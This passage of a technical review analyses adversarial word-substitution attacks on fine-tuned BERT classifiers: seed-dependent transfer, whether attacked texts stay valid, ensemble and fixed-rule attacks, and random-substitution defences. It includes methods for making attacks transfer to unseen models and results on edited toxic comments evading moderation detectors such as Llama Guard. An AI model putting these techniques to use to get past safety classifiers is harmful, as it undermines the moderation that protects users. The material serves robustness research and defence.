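The assumption of equal starting margins favors transfer. An attack succeeds most easily on texts where the source model's margin is already small, and some of those margins are small only because of the source's seed. A model fine-tuned with a different seed will tend to have somewhat larger margins on the same texts. The transfer rate covers only texts on which the attack succeeded, so this selection lowers it further, even if every substitution reduces both models' margins by the same amount.

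### How much instances of BERT differ

If changing the seed had no effect on how a classifier responds to edited text, ρ would be 1 and the argument would fail. The best evidence that instances differ comes from the 100 fine-tunings by McCoy and colleagues. They tested the classifiers on unfamiliar sentence pairs from HANS, a dataset that exposes classifiers that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. HANS has 30 types of sentence pair, and a shortcut gives the wrong answer on half of them. The table compares three of these with the ordinary test data from MNLI.

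| Sentence pairs | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Mean | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI pairs | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% | below 0.5 |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
| Distracting phrase added ("The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" / "The doctors saw the manager") | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 |
| Passive turned into active ("The senators were helped by the managers" / "The senators helped the managers") | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |

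The instances agreed closely on ordinary pairs. All 100 were right on the same 6,526 of 9,815 examples and wrong on the same 526. Only eight examples split the instances evenly, with 50 right and 50 wrong, and McCoy and colleagues suggest that these lie close to a decision boundary that is fairly consistent across instances.

McCoy and colleagues attribute the much wider variation on unfamiliar sentences to the many sets of weights that fit the training data about equally well. Chance determines which set a training run reaches, and the difference matters mainly for sentences unlike the training data. Text containing several unusual synonyms may also be unlike the training data, so more of an attack's damage could be specific to the model it was run against than the models' agreement on ordinary text would suggest.

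The results on passive sentences support the opposing view. These sentences are also unfamiliar, but no instance classified more than 4% of them correctly, so this weakness comes from the training recipe rather than any particular seed. The same experiments therefore show both a weakness that all the instances share and others that vary greatly between them.

Han, Pang and Wu (2021), in *Robust Transfer Learning with Pretrained Language Models through Adapters*, also fine-tuned BERT ten times on RTE with different seeds and found a large standard deviation in accuracy. The spread was much smaller when they froze the pre-trained weights and trained only adapters, small layers inserted into the network. Zhang and colleagues traced many failed runs on RTE to the optimiser, so part of the spread may come from failed training rather than from equally good models with different weaknesses. Han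 and colleagues also found that PWWS fooled the adapter models less often on film reviews, but they did not test adversarial examples made against one model on a model trained with another seed.

In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021), Zafar, Donini and colleagues compared which words pairs of classifiers relied on when the two differed only in the random starting values of the layers added to the pre-trained network. For each text that both classified alike, they listed the 25% of words or word pieces that mattered most to each classifier, then divided the number of entries on both lists by the number on at least one. Two lists of five words with four in common would score 4/6, or 67%. For BERT on single sentences from film reviews, the average score was between 53% and 68%, depending on how they measured importance.

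The measure closest to TextFooler's ranking is KernelSHAP, which hides different combinations of words and records how the model's output changes. With this measure, the overlap in important words was 63% between the two trained BERTs and 23% between a trained classifier and one whose added layers still had random values. On three other datasets, the overlap between the two trained BERTs was 57% to 72%. Because the trained classifiers shared most but not all of their important words, a new attack on another instance might start with a different word, though the old edits could still damage both models about equally. Zafar and colleagues measured only word importance and ran no attacks.

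### Fixed test sentences and optimised attacks

A defender of the shared-weakness view can reply that HANS results are weak evidence about adversarial examples. The HANS sentences follow fixed templates, and nobody optimised them against a particular instance. They also test whether a model understands sentence structure, while a word-substitution attack changes words and mostly keeps the structure. Two instances could disagree about who visited whom and still respond almost identically when an attack replaces "film" with "flick".

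This reply limits what HANS can show, and McCoy and colleagues' results give no estimate of ρ for synonyms. More recent results also suggest that fixed text can affect different seeds similarly. In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and P (2026) used synthetic data to test attack strings that nobody had optimised on two seeds of a different fine-tuned encoder, and found average success rates only 1.1 percentage points apart.

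However, tests on fixed sentences could also understate the problem, because an attack searches for edits that affect the source model unusually strongly, and templates are not selected this way. Even if two instances respond almost identically to the average substitution, the attacker uses the most extreme substitutions, where effects specific to one instance are likely to be largest. Average success rates can also hide differences, because two models may fail equally often on different texts.

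### Attacks on images that separate the two parts

Experiments on images come closer to testing the selection argument, because they change how the search chooses its edits and then measure transfer. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built an attack specifically to avoid transfer. He trained one ResNet18, a common image classifier, as the source, and ten more from different random starting weights. A standard attack repeatedly adjusts an image to bring the source closer to a chosen wrong class. Nakkiran's version also kept the other ten classifiers correct, by minimising

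L(f, x, y_wrong) + average over i of L(f_i, x, y)

Here L is the loss, which measures how far a classifier's output is from a given label. The source classifier is f, the other classifiers are f_i, the altered image is x, and its true label is y.

Nakkiran then tried the images on a newly trained ResNet18 that the search had not used. With a limit on the change to each pixel, the standard attack succeeded on the source 99.6% of the time and on the new classifier 52.1% of the time. His version succeeded on the source 98.6% of the time but on the new classifier only 0.8% of the time. With a limit on the total size of the change, the standard attack transferred 82.5% of the time and his version 1.7% of the time.

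These results show that an attack can fool an image classifier using only private weaknesses. But the standard attack transferred much more often, so the results don't establish that an ordinary search finds mostly private weaknesses. Nakkiran needed ten extra classifiers to keep the attack from exploiting shared ones. TextFooler has no penalty for exploiting shared weaknesses, so its edits probably use some of both.

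Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features of the data. They also thought Nakkiran's repetition of their relabelling experiment supported their account. A classifier trained on images from the standard attack classified 23.7% of ordinary test images correctly, but one trained on the non-transferring images managed only 2.5%. The second classifier learned nothing useful about the real classes from perturbations that did not transfer, as one would expect if transfer depends on shared fragile features.

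An attacker can also try to remove the private part. If the search scores each candidate by its average damage over n reseeded models, the private effects partly cancel, and their variance falls from σ_p² to σ_p²/n. The share of the measured damage that should survive on a new model becomes

ρ_n = σ_c² / (σ_c² + σ_p²/n)

With the 70% used earlier, this gives 82% for two models and 92% for five. For ten candidates per word, searching against five models instead of one would lower the average measured damage from 1.2 to about 1.05 per substitution, but raise the expected damage to a new model from 0.84 to about 0.96. The attack would be less successful on the models used in the search and more successful on others, as happened with Wallace and colleagues' trigger for "who" questions when they added a second seed.

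Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks*, applied this idea to images. They assumed that the attacker knows the target's architecture and training data but not its weights, which depend on chance. They treated the weights as a random variable and sought the perturbation δ that minimises

E over θ of p(y | x + δ, θ)

where θ is a set of weights and p is the probability that a network with those weights gives the correct label y. To approximate the average, they saved several sets of weights during one training run. They added noise and periodically raised the learning rate so that the sets would differ, then used a different set at each step of the attack.

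This raised the success rate of transferred attacks against other ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The rate rose from 56.6% to 84.8% under a limit on the total change to an image, and from 47.8% to 78.7% under a limit on the change to each pixel. The lower figures are for attacks on a single network trained for the same number of passes through the data. Gubri and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need four or five independently trained networks to match the higher ones. If an attack on one network overfits to its weights, the selection argument implies a gain of this kind.

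Randomly changing the input during the search has a similar effect. Gu and colleagues describe resizing and padding the image at random at each step, so that the attack cannot rely on exact pixel positions. Doing this more often improves transfer and reduces success against the source model by a much smaller amount. In Gubri and colleagues' experiments, this technique alone raised the transfer rate of attacks run against a single ResNet-50 from 56.6% to 83.2% under the limit on total change.

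The shape of the loss surface may explain why both techniques work. According to *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023), earlier research on images found that adversarial examples that transfer poorly often lie at local maxima of the source model's loss. The loss at such a point is higher than anywhere nearby, but a network with slightly different weights may have its maximum elsewhere. An attack that has to work for several sets of weights, or for several versions of the image, cannot depend on a narrow peak in the loss.

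Word substitution may leave less room for overfitting than image attacks do. An image attack can combine tiny changes to thousands of pixels, all fitted to one network's gradients, while TextFooler has only a short list of synonyms for each word. But TextFooler usually stops soon after the source model misclassifies the text, so if even a modest part of the attack's effect is specific to that model, the edits could fail to fool a second one. The image results support the idea that attacks overfit, but estimating the size of the effect in BERT requires data on transfer between text classifiers fine-tuned with different random seeds, which Yuan and colleagues measured.

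## The view that most successful attacks are bad text

If an attack garbles a review until its meaning is lost, we learn little about the classifier from its wrong answer. Hauser and colleagues tried to measure how often attacks do this.

They attacked BERT base models fine-tuned on AG News and on Yelp, a collection of customer reviews labelled positive or negative. They used TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE. The last two choose replacement words from those a pre-trained BERT predicts would fit the sentence.

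### Rating one substitution at a time

Hauser and colleagues showed crowd workers 100 substitutions from each attack, with the surrounding words, before and after the change. Five workers rated each substitution from 1 to 7 for how strongly they agreed that it preserved the meaning. The average rating was above 5 ("somewhat agree") for only 24% of TextFooler's substitutions, 13% of PWWS's, 7% of BERT-Attack's and 3% of BAE's.

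The papers that introduced these attacks reported more favourable human judgements. Hauser and colleagues attribute this to how the judges were questioned. People comparing two long documents that differ in a few words will probably call them similar without studying the changes.

PWWS scores low even though it takes its synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary-like database. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) attributes the problem to words with several senses. For example, WordNet lists "urge" as a synonym for "recommend" in the sense of pressing someone to do something, which is the wrong sense for "I highly recommend it". Of 26,600 words that PWWS replaced in AG News texts, 20.2% received a synonym in the right sense and 75.4% received one in a wrong sense. The exact shares are uncertain because software decided which sense applied.

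The similarity checks miss many of these errors. Chiang and Lee found that the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses, gave nearly the same similarity score whether they replaced words with true synonyms or with antonyms. They also attacked three BERT models fine-tuned with different settings, using 100 texts for each, and found the same faults each time. The poor substitutions therefore seem to come from the attack's design, whichever model it targets.

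### From single substitutions to whole attacks

Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid only if every substitution in it is acceptable. If q is the share of acceptable substitutions and p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words, they estimate the share of valid attacks as

P(valid) ≈ sum over i of p(i) · qⁱ

With TextFooler's q of 0.24, an attack has a 24% chance of being valid if it changes one word, 5.8% if it changes two, and 1.4% if it changes three. According to Chiang and Lee, TextFooler changes about nine of the 38.6 words in an average AG News text, which gives a chance of about three in a million. Nearly all the valid attacks in the estimate must therefore change very few words.

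By the formula, the share of successful attacks that are valid is about 4% for TextFooler, slightly lower for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. These figures are the basis for Hauser and colleagues' claim that 96% to 99% of successful attacks are invalid.

Multiplying q by itself assumes the substitutions in a text are independent, which Hauser and colleagues acknowledge is false. They expect the true share of valid attacks to be even lower. Readers probably become less forgiving as changes add up. Most of the attacks also choose the last substitution for its similarity to the original, so the earlier ones must be worse than average. For example, if two substitutions have a 36% and a 12% chance of being acceptable, the average is still 24%, but the chance that both are acceptable is 4.3% instead of 5.8%.

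Dependence between substitutions could also raise the share of valid attacks. Some texts may contain mostly words with good synonyms, while others contain names and technical terms that have none. In the extreme case, where every attack changes the same number of words and either all or none of its substitutions are acceptable, 24% of TextFooler's attacks would be valid. Most would still fail the test, but the 4% figure depends heavily on assuming that substitutions are independent.

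### Whether readers would change the label

A text can lose part of its meaning and still have the same correct label. TextFooler turned a film's "clever bits" into "clever smithereens", which is bad English but still praise. A misclassification is a real error if the correct label hasn't changed, and many more attacks are valid by that standard than if the text must keep its full meaning.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people about texts from nine attacks on sentiment classifiers. The participants saw each text without its original and decided whether it was positive or negative. They gave the dataset's label to 88.8% of unedited texts and 71.9% of adversarial ones. They gave it to 85.9% of TextFooler's texts, which was not significantly different from the rate for unedited texts.

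| Attack | Acceptable substitutions (Hauser and colleagues) | Estimated valid attacks (Hauser and colleagues) | Texts that readers gave the original label (Dyrmishi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | about 4% | 85.9% |
| PWWS | 13% | slightly under 4% | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | under 2% | 71.1% |
| BAE | 3% | about 1% | 55.4% |

The two studies rank the attacks in the same order despite using different datasets and models. Their percentages differ so much because they measure different things. When Dyrmishi and colleagues showed participants both versions of a text, TextFooler's edits scored only 2.47 out of 4 for preserving meaning, so these readers also noticed the damage. BAE's 55.4% is hardly better than the 50% that readers who could not understand the texts would get by guessing between two labels.

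Results from other evaluations vary with the task. For *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024) collected about 940,000 edited toxic comments from 25 versions of existing attacks, some of which misspell words instead of replacing them. Annotators still considered 88.5% of a sample toxic. In a small test on financial news, *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) found that the original label still applied to 59% of examples from a new attack and 50% from an existing one.

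Fact-checking produced much worse results, perhaps because one changed word can make a true claim false. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) gives the example of an attack that replaced "athlete" with "maid" in "Teck was a professional athlete". Human judges found that only 11% of that team's adversarial examples kept their meaning. For another attack, *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports that 7% of the judged examples kept their meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. Nearly all of these examples targeted a model trained to resist attacks, which may have required more drastic edits.

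The later studies therefore support Hauser and colleagues' claim that the attacks damage meaning but, at least for sentiment, not their stronger conclusion that the classifier correctly labels changed text in 96% of TextFooler's successes.

### Stricter limits on similarity

Another way to test the bad-text view is to forbid poor substitutions and see how many attacks still succeed. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked crowd workers how similar two words or two texts had to be for people to agree, on average, that they meant the same thing. They then raised TextFooler's minimum word similarity from 0.5 to 0.90, required a sentence similarity of at least 0.98 and added a grammar checker.

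With these limits, the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on the MR film reviews and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp. Across five datasets, it fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. A weak search does not seem to explain the drop. When Morris and colleagues used the genetic attack's more thorough search under the same limits, it succeeded on only 12.0% of the MR reviews, despite making more than 160 times as many queries.

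Hauser and colleagues object that these limits also exclude substitutions that people accept. The limits are set where the average rating is high enough, but workers approved of some substitutions with lower similarity scores. They also found that TextFooler's sentence check compares each new version with the previous one instead of the original, so a text can change a lot through small steps. Comparing every version with the original, without raising the threshold, cut the attack's success rate from 84.99% to 24.95% on AG News and from 90.47% to 49.22% on Yelp.

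Some valid adversarial examples remain under the strictest limits. Morris and colleagues changed "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", and BERT's prediction changed from negative to positive. A reader would still understand the sentence as negative, so bad text does not explain every successful attack.

### Rare words and words from the wrong topic

Hauser and colleagues also counted how often the original and replacement words appear in the training data, and checked whether each word's relative frequency is highest in texts with the correct label.

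| Attack and dataset | Median occurrences, original word | Median occurrences, replacement | Most frequent under the correct label, original word | Most frequent under the correct label, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, AG News | 736 | 18 | 67% | 25% |
| PWWS, AG News | 889 | 24 | 60% | 16% |
| BERT-Attack, AG News | 585 | 344 | 66% | 23% |
| BAE, AG News | 617 | 4 | 53% | 9% |
| TextFooler, Yelp | 4,240 | 19 | 73% | 45% |

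AG News has four topics, so a word unrelated to all of them would be most frequent in the correct topic about 25% of the time. TextFooler's replacements are close to that rate, which suggests that the attack works largely by removing evidence for the correct topic. PWWS and BAE also introduce many words that point to a wrong topic. Hauser and colleagues remark that nobody would be surprised if such substitutions fooled a bag-of-words model, which only counts words.

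Every BERT fine-tuned on AG News learns from the same 120,000 texts, so adding a business word to a sports story, or removing a word that strongly indicates sports, should make all the instances more likely to misclassify it. Based on the word counts, we should therefore expect part of an attack's damage to carry over to other instances, much as we would on the shared-weakness view.

The prediction is less certain for very rare words. If a word appears in only 18 training examples, its effect may depend more on the order of those examples, or on what the model learned about the word in pre-training. Rarity could therefore increase the damage specific to one model, while a strong association with the wrong label should increase the damage shared across models.

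*Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020) also found that attacks favour rare words. Replacements were consistently less frequent than the originals across several datasets and attacks, even after excluding words that never occurred in training. Human attackers rely on rare words much less. In *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022), the difference in frequency had an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.2 for human attackers and at least 0.5 for four automated attacks.

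If unfamiliar words cause the errors, training on such words should reduce them. Hauser and colleagues tested this by adding copies of the training texts in which they replaced important words with random neighbours from the collection of synonym vectors. TextFooler's success rate fell from 84.99% to 52.37% on AG News and from 90.47% to 29.79% on Yelp. Accuracy on ordinary texts hardly changed.

### Why small random changes undo an attack

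Hauser and colleagues' second defence leaves the model's weights unchanged. It makes eight versions of each incoming text, replacing a random 40% of the words (apart from very common ones such as "the") with random neighbours. The model scores all eight versions, and the defence picks the label with the highest total score.

On the unchanged AG News model, this procedure cut TextFooler's success rate from 84.99% to 10.32%, so it corrected about 88% of the errors. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell from 94.57% to 87.89%. On Yelp, the attack's success rate fell from 90.47% to 6.07%, and accuracy on ordinary texts fell from 97.31% to 94.50%. Combined with the extra training, the vote reduced TextFooler's success rate on AG News to 3.93%, and accuracy on ordinary texts was 93.84%.

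These figures show how easily existing adversarial texts stop working, which is what matters when someone replays them on another model. They do not show how well the defence would stop a determined attacker, because the researchers generated the texts against the model alone and applied the vote afterwards. The researchers acknowledge that a real attacker would query the whole system, including the vote, but they did not test this.

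Such fragility can have a cause that the models share, so it doesn't show that each example exploits an accident of one model's boundary. Suppose two instances both classify a text correctly with a margin of 3.0, and an attack's substitutions lower both margins by 3.2, to −0.2, purely because of associations in the training data. Random replacement removes about 40% of the attacker's words, which might restore 1.3 of the margin, while changes to other words might lower it by 0.5. The margin becomes +0.6 and the error disappears, although its cause was entirely shared. A third instance that started with a margin of 3.4 would classify the attacked text correctly without any defence, even though the attack lowered its margin by the same amount.

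TextFooler usually stops near BERT's decision boundary, as shown by ten randomly chosen attacks on MR reviews that Morris and colleagues print with BERT's confidence scores. TextFooler succeeded on nine, and in seven of those BERT gave the wrong label a probability of only 50.4% to 65.5%. The highest probability was 99.8%, for a review in which TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable". That edit arguably reversed the meaning, so BERT's confident answer may have been right.

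### What invalid examples do to a transfer rate

An edit like "just memorable" will probably change the answer of any competent classifier. A transfer test would record each of those changes as an error, although the models have read the new sentence correctly. Let v be the share of adversarial texts that keep their label, t the transfer rate among them, and u the share of the remaining texts on which the target gives up the original label. Then

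measured transfer rate = v · t + (1 − v) · u

Suppose that the transfer rate among valid examples is 35% and that the target model drops the original label on 90% of the invalid ones. If 95% of the examples are valid, the measured transfer rate is 37.8%. If only 75% are valid, it is 48.8%. An attack can therefore appear to transfer better because it damages more texts. The size and even the direction of this effect depend on how often the target drops the original label on invalid examples. When an edit leaves nonsense with no clear label, the target may keep the original label by chance.

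If only 4% of examples were valid, we could learn almost nothing about them from the measured transfer rate, because changing their own rate from 0% to 100% would move the total by only four points. Dyrmishi and colleagues' results suggest that this problem is much smaller for TextFooler on sentiment and much larger for BAE.

*Elephant in the Room* (2020) compared several attacks on sentiment classifiers and found the pattern expected from this arithmetic. TextFooler generally produced the best text but transferred worst, while TYC transferred better but preserved content poorly. TextFooler also tends to stop near the decision boundary, which could also explain its low transfer, so the comparison does not establish how much text quality contributed.

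Filtering out invalid examples gives a more direct test. Zhu and colleagues automatically filtered their adversarial toxic comments, after which annotators considered 94.2% of a sample toxic, and tried them on detectors that the attacks had not targeted. On comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, the detector detoxify missed 9.1% of the original toxic comments and 36.2% of the filtered adversarial ones. Llama Guard's miss rate rose from 43.8% to 77.2%, while the rate for OpenAI's moderation service fell from 24.1% to 21.7%. The increases are too large to be explained by the roughly 6% of examples that were not toxic, so part of the transfer must be genuine. However, these detectors differ from the source models in far more than their random seeds.

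Invalid examples distort comparisons between targets less than they distort individual transfer rates, provided that the researcher tests every target on the same adversarial texts. Suppose two targets have transfer rates of 35% and 25% on valid examples, and both predict a different label from the original on 90% of invalid ones. If 75% of the examples are valid, the measured rates are 48.8% and 41.3%. Both are too high, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 7.5, but the order is still correct.

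## How much transfer is lost when only the seed changes

If fine-tuned models share most of their weak spots, nearly every edit that fools one BERT classifier should also fool a copy fine-tuned with a different seed. Many edits should fail on the copy if attacks overfit to the model they were built against. The bad-text view also predicts high transfer wherever an edit has changed the text's meaning, because both models would then be right to change their answers. A high transfer rate would therefore fit two of the three views, while a low one would favour overfitting.

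Di Giovanni and Brambilla's random word strings fooled reseeded BERTs 99% of the time on CoLA, or about 40% at high confidence, but those strings were not edits of real texts. The main evidence on word-substitution attacks comes from Yuan and colleagues (final version 2021), who measured transfer between reseeded copies as part of a much larger comparison.

### Sixty-three models and their second copies

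Yuan and colleagues studied 63 models, including LSTMs, convolutional networks and several models related to BERT. The models differed in architecture, size, tokenisation (whether a model reads text as characters, pieces of words or whole words) and word vectors. The researchers attacked them with PWWS and the genetic attack on AG News and the MR film reviews, then tested each model's adversarial examples on the others.

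Sixty-three models form 3,906 pairs of source and target, counting each direction separately because transfer is not symmetric. Yuan and colleagues found that examples made against BERT-type models transferred slightly worse than others, but that BERT-type models were much harder to fool with examples made against other models. Two copies that differ only in seed should show this kind of asymmetry only by chance.

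The same-recipe baseline is the transfer rate between two copies of a model that differ only in seed. Yuan and colleagues treat it as the highest rate an attacker could in theory achieve with a single substitute model, because no other model should resemble the target more closely. The loss caused by the seed is 100% minus this baseline. With a baseline of 60%, for example, 40 of every 100 examples that fooled one copy would fail on the other.

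### A small difference can hide a large loss

In Yuan and colleagues' comparison of architectures on AG News, transfer is 0.197 below the baseline under PWWS and 0.018 below it under the genetic attack.

Neither number shows how much transfer is lost when only the seed changes. The table gives two invented cases that would both produce the genetic attack's shortfall of 0.018.

| | High baseline | Low baseline |
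|---|---|---|
| Transfer to a reseeded copy | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Transfer to a different architecture | 0.882 | 0.332 |
| Loss from changing the seed | 10 points | 65 points |
| Further loss from changing the architecture | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |

A high baseline transfer rate between models that differ only in seed would mean that the attack mostly exploits weaknesses all the models share. A low rate would mean that it mostly exploits accidents of one training run, in which case the examples could hardly transfer better to a different architecture.

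The gap between 0.197 and 0.018 shows that the effect of architecture on transfer depends on the attack. PWWS follows a list of replacements tailored to the source model, which would work poorly on another architecture if the two rely on different words. The genetic attack's random search may find edits that damage almost any model, or combinations that work only on the source, and either outcome could make architecture look unimportant.

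The two attacks also succeed on different texts. Run directly against all 63 models on AG News, PWWS had a success rate of 69.1% and averaged 176 queries per text, while the genetic attack had a success rate of 82.4% and averaged 381. The genetic attack's examples therefore probably include more texts that the source model had classified correctly by a wide margin. Examples made from such texts should transfer less well when an attack stops at the source model's first error.

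Yuan and colleagues found that tokenisation affected transfer more than architecture, word vectors or size in every comparison. If an attack replaces "glorious" with "splendiferous", a model that reads whole words may treat the new word as unknown, while BERT splits it into familiar pieces. BERTs fine-tuned with different seeds all split it the same way, so they avoid this obstacle to transfer.

### How high the baseline is

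The appendix to Yuan and colleagues' study has a table of transfer rates for older networks. Five cells on its diagonal, for LSTM and convolutional models, range from 0.53 to 0.69. From their position, these appear to be rates between models that differ only in initialisation. If so, changing the initialisation alone made between 31% and 47% of the adversarial examples fail to transfer. That is a large loss for models with the same design and training data, but the range may not apply to BERT, because these networks do not start from its pre-trained weights.

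The comparison of architectures also contains a transfer rate of 0.396 from "BERT" to "BERT". The label "BERT" includes RoBERTa and ALBERT here, so this rate does not show that 60% of adversarial examples fail when only the seed changes.

The transfer rate between two BERTs that differ only in their fine-tuning seed is probably higher than 0.396. Yuan and colleagues found that adversarial examples consistently transferred better between models of the same kind than between different kinds. Within the BERT family, models pre-trained on more data also better resisted examples made against models pre-trained on less. Reseeded copies have identical pre-training, so neither has this advantage over the other.

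An average over all 63 models may be too high a baseline for BERT. Yuan and colleagues found that BERT-type models spread their "attention" over more words than other models did, which made it harder to change their answers by replacing only a few words. If a prediction rests on many words, an attack has to combine several modest effects to reverse it. Some of those effects may be weaker in a copy fine-tuned with a different seed, so that copy would still classify the text correctly.

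Yuan and colleagues' looser way of counting transfers also raises the reported rates somewhat. If a target was wrong on 5% of the originals and stayed wrong on them after the edits, a reported rate of 0.396 would correspond to a strict rate of about 0.36 ((0.396 − 0.05)/0.95 = 0.364).

### Several different models can beat a twin

Yuan and colleagues also attacked several models at once. They averaged the raw scores of a small group of models, called an ensemble, and looked for word substitutions that changed the ensemble's prediction. They then tested the resulting examples on models outside the ensemble.

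Choosing the group is itself a hard search, since 63 models can form nearly 68 million different groups of six. Yuan and colleagues used a genetic algorithm that combined the members of promising groups and occasionally swapped one model for another. It scored each group S by how well its members covered the pool of target models T:

f(S) = average over targets t in T of [max over members s of (min over attacks a of r(s, t, a))]

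r(s, t, a) is the fraction of examples made with attack a against model s that fool model t, where s and t are always different models. For each target, the formula takes each member's worse result from the two attacks, then selects the best member.

Suppose a group has two members and is tested on two targets. If we take the worse attack each time, the first member's examples fool the targets at rates of 0.50 and 0.20, and the second member's at 0.30 and 0.35. The group's score is the average of the best rate for each target, 0.50 and 0.35, which is 0.425. The second member transfers less well overall, but it raises the group's score because it fools the second target more often than the first member does.

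A senior researcher also selected groups by hand, starting with the model whose examples transferred best and adding models that differed from it. In most cases, the algorithm's groups produced examples that transferred better than those from the hand-picked groups, especially when the groups were small. Beyond six models, each addition brought a smaller gain.

In some cases, the ensembles' examples transferred at a higher average rate than the same-recipe baseline, which is strong evidence that the seed matters. If reseeded copies responded identically to every edit, an example that fooled one would always fool the other, and no ensemble could do better.

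The model of shared and private damage used earlier can explain how a group of less similar models might beat a twin. Suppose that 60% of the variance in a substitution's effect is common to all models trained on the dataset, 10% is specific to the target's design and pre-training, and 30% depends on the seed. A reseeded copy shares the first two parts with the target, so 70% of the damage measured on it should carry over. An ensemble of six other designs shares only the common 60%, but the remaining 40% largely cancels when their scores are averaged:

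0.60 / (0.60 + 0.40/6) = 0.90

Ninety percent of the damage measured on the ensemble should carry over to the target. The measured damage will be smaller on the ensemble than on the twin, but the target should be damaged slightly more. With ten candidates per word and a standard deviation of 1 in damage on a single model, the expected damage to the target is about 1.13 for the ensemble and 1.08 for the twin.

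The result would be different if the design accounted for more of the variance. If 40% of the variance were common to all models, 30% specific to the design and 30% to the seed, the twin would still pass on 1.08, but the ensemble only about 0.87. An ensemble of different designs can therefore beat a twin if the seed has a substantial effect and the design a fairly small one.

Yuan and colleagues compare averages over many targets, so their result does not establish that an ensemble beats a reseeded copy when the target is BERT. Changing an ensemble's answer may also take more substitutions than changing one model's. Some of the gain could then come from altering the text more, which would make the examples less likely to keep their original label.

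### Replacement rules that need no target model

Yuan and colleagues also reduced the ensemble attack to fixed rules, such as replacing *brilliant* with *brainy* in a positive review. An attacker can apply these rules without querying the target, so the rules cannot depend on anything specific to the target's seed unless the target was used to produce them.

To find the rules, Yuan and colleagues tried each possible replacement for each word in the training texts and recorded how the scores of a six-model ensemble changed. A rule's priority, which they call its salience, is the average over those texts of

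(fall in the correct label's score) + (sum of the rises in the other labels' scores)

With two labels, a rule's salience is the average amount by which it lowers the ensemble's margin. If replacing "brilliant" lowers the margin by 0.8 in one positive review and by 1.2 in another, the rule's salience is 1.0. To attack a new text, the method applies rules in descending order of salience until it has replaced the permitted share of words, which was 30% in these experiments.

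For comparison, Yuan and colleagues made a second set of rules from word counts, without using a classifier. They use pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often a word appears with a label than chance would predict. A PMI rule gets a high priority if the new word is less associated with the correct label than the old word and more associated with the wrong labels.

The table gives the share of texts on which each method succeeded. PWWS and the genetic attack ran afresh against each target.

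| Target and dataset | Ensemble rules | PMI rules | PWWS | Genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 63 models, AG News | 69.0% | 39.6% | 69.1% | 82.4% |
| BERT, AG News | 33.0% | 19.7% | 33.2% | 65.5% |
| All 63 models, MR | 87.7% | 79.0% | 92.0% | 95.8% |
| BERT, MR | 58.3% | 45.1% | 78.5% | 92.8% |

On AG News, the ensemble rules did as well against BERT as PWWS, which queried the model it was attacking an average of 178 times per text. The tie is some evidence of shared weaknesses, because PWWS seems to have gained almost nothing from access to BERT's scores. But it is also partly due to PWWS's weak search, since the genetic attack succeeded on nearly twice as many texts under the same 30% limit. On MR, PWWS beat the rules by about 20 percentage points.

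The rules may also fail for reasons other than weaknesses specific to one model. A rule gives a replacement the same priority in every text with a given label, while an attack with access to the model can find swaps that work in one sentence but not in another. Even if exactly the same swaps in the same sentences fooled both of two BERTs that differ only in seed, fixed rules would still miss many of them. The gap of more than 30 points between the rules and the genetic attack therefore combines the effects of context, the search and the particular target model.

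The PMI rules show most clearly what comes from the training data. Using only word counts, they fooled BERT on 19.7% of the AG News texts and 45.1% of the MR reviews. A new seed should not remove this weakness altogether. For example, the training data associated "splendid" with positive reviews even more strongly than "excellent", and not at all with negative ones. Replacing "excellent" with "splendid" in a negative review therefore pushes a classifier towards the wrong answer, although a reader would hardly notice the difference.

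The rules probably succeed partly because they replace more words. PWWS stops when the label changes, but the rules are applied without access to the target's predictions and keep replacing words until they reach the limit. When Jin and colleagues replaced random words in MR reviews, changing only about one word in six, BERT misclassified about a fifth of the reviews it had previously classified correctly. Replacing up to 30% of the words should cause more errors.

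Such heavy editing also strengthens the bad-text objection. Some of the rules Yuan and colleagues list are mild, such as changing "flaws" to "flaw" or "bizarre" to "outlandish". Others are odd or change the meaning, such as "web" to "network" and "average" to "mediocre". A reader might overlook one of these, but a review in which nearly a third of the words have changed may no longer have a clear label.

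The six models in the ensemble were also among the 63 targets, so the overall results include models that helped produce the rules. Yuan and colleagues avoided this overlap in a further experiment on SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs. They rebuilt the pool for that task, derived new rules, and tested them on three models they had not used in either step. They compared the results with those of TextFooler, which they ran separately against each model.

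| Target on SNLI | Ensemble rules | TextFooler | TextFooler's average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 72.4% | 72.9% | 24.8 |
| DecompAtt | 73.8% | 75.8% | 23.7 |
| XLNet | 68.4% | 67.7% | 24.4 |

XLNet is the closest of the three to BERT, since it is also a large pre-trained language model. It was not used to produce the rules, yet they fooled it about as often as an attack with access to its scores did. SNLI is especially favourable to this kind of attack because single words can be closely tied to one label, as "nobody" is to contradiction.

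## What separately tuned models still have in common

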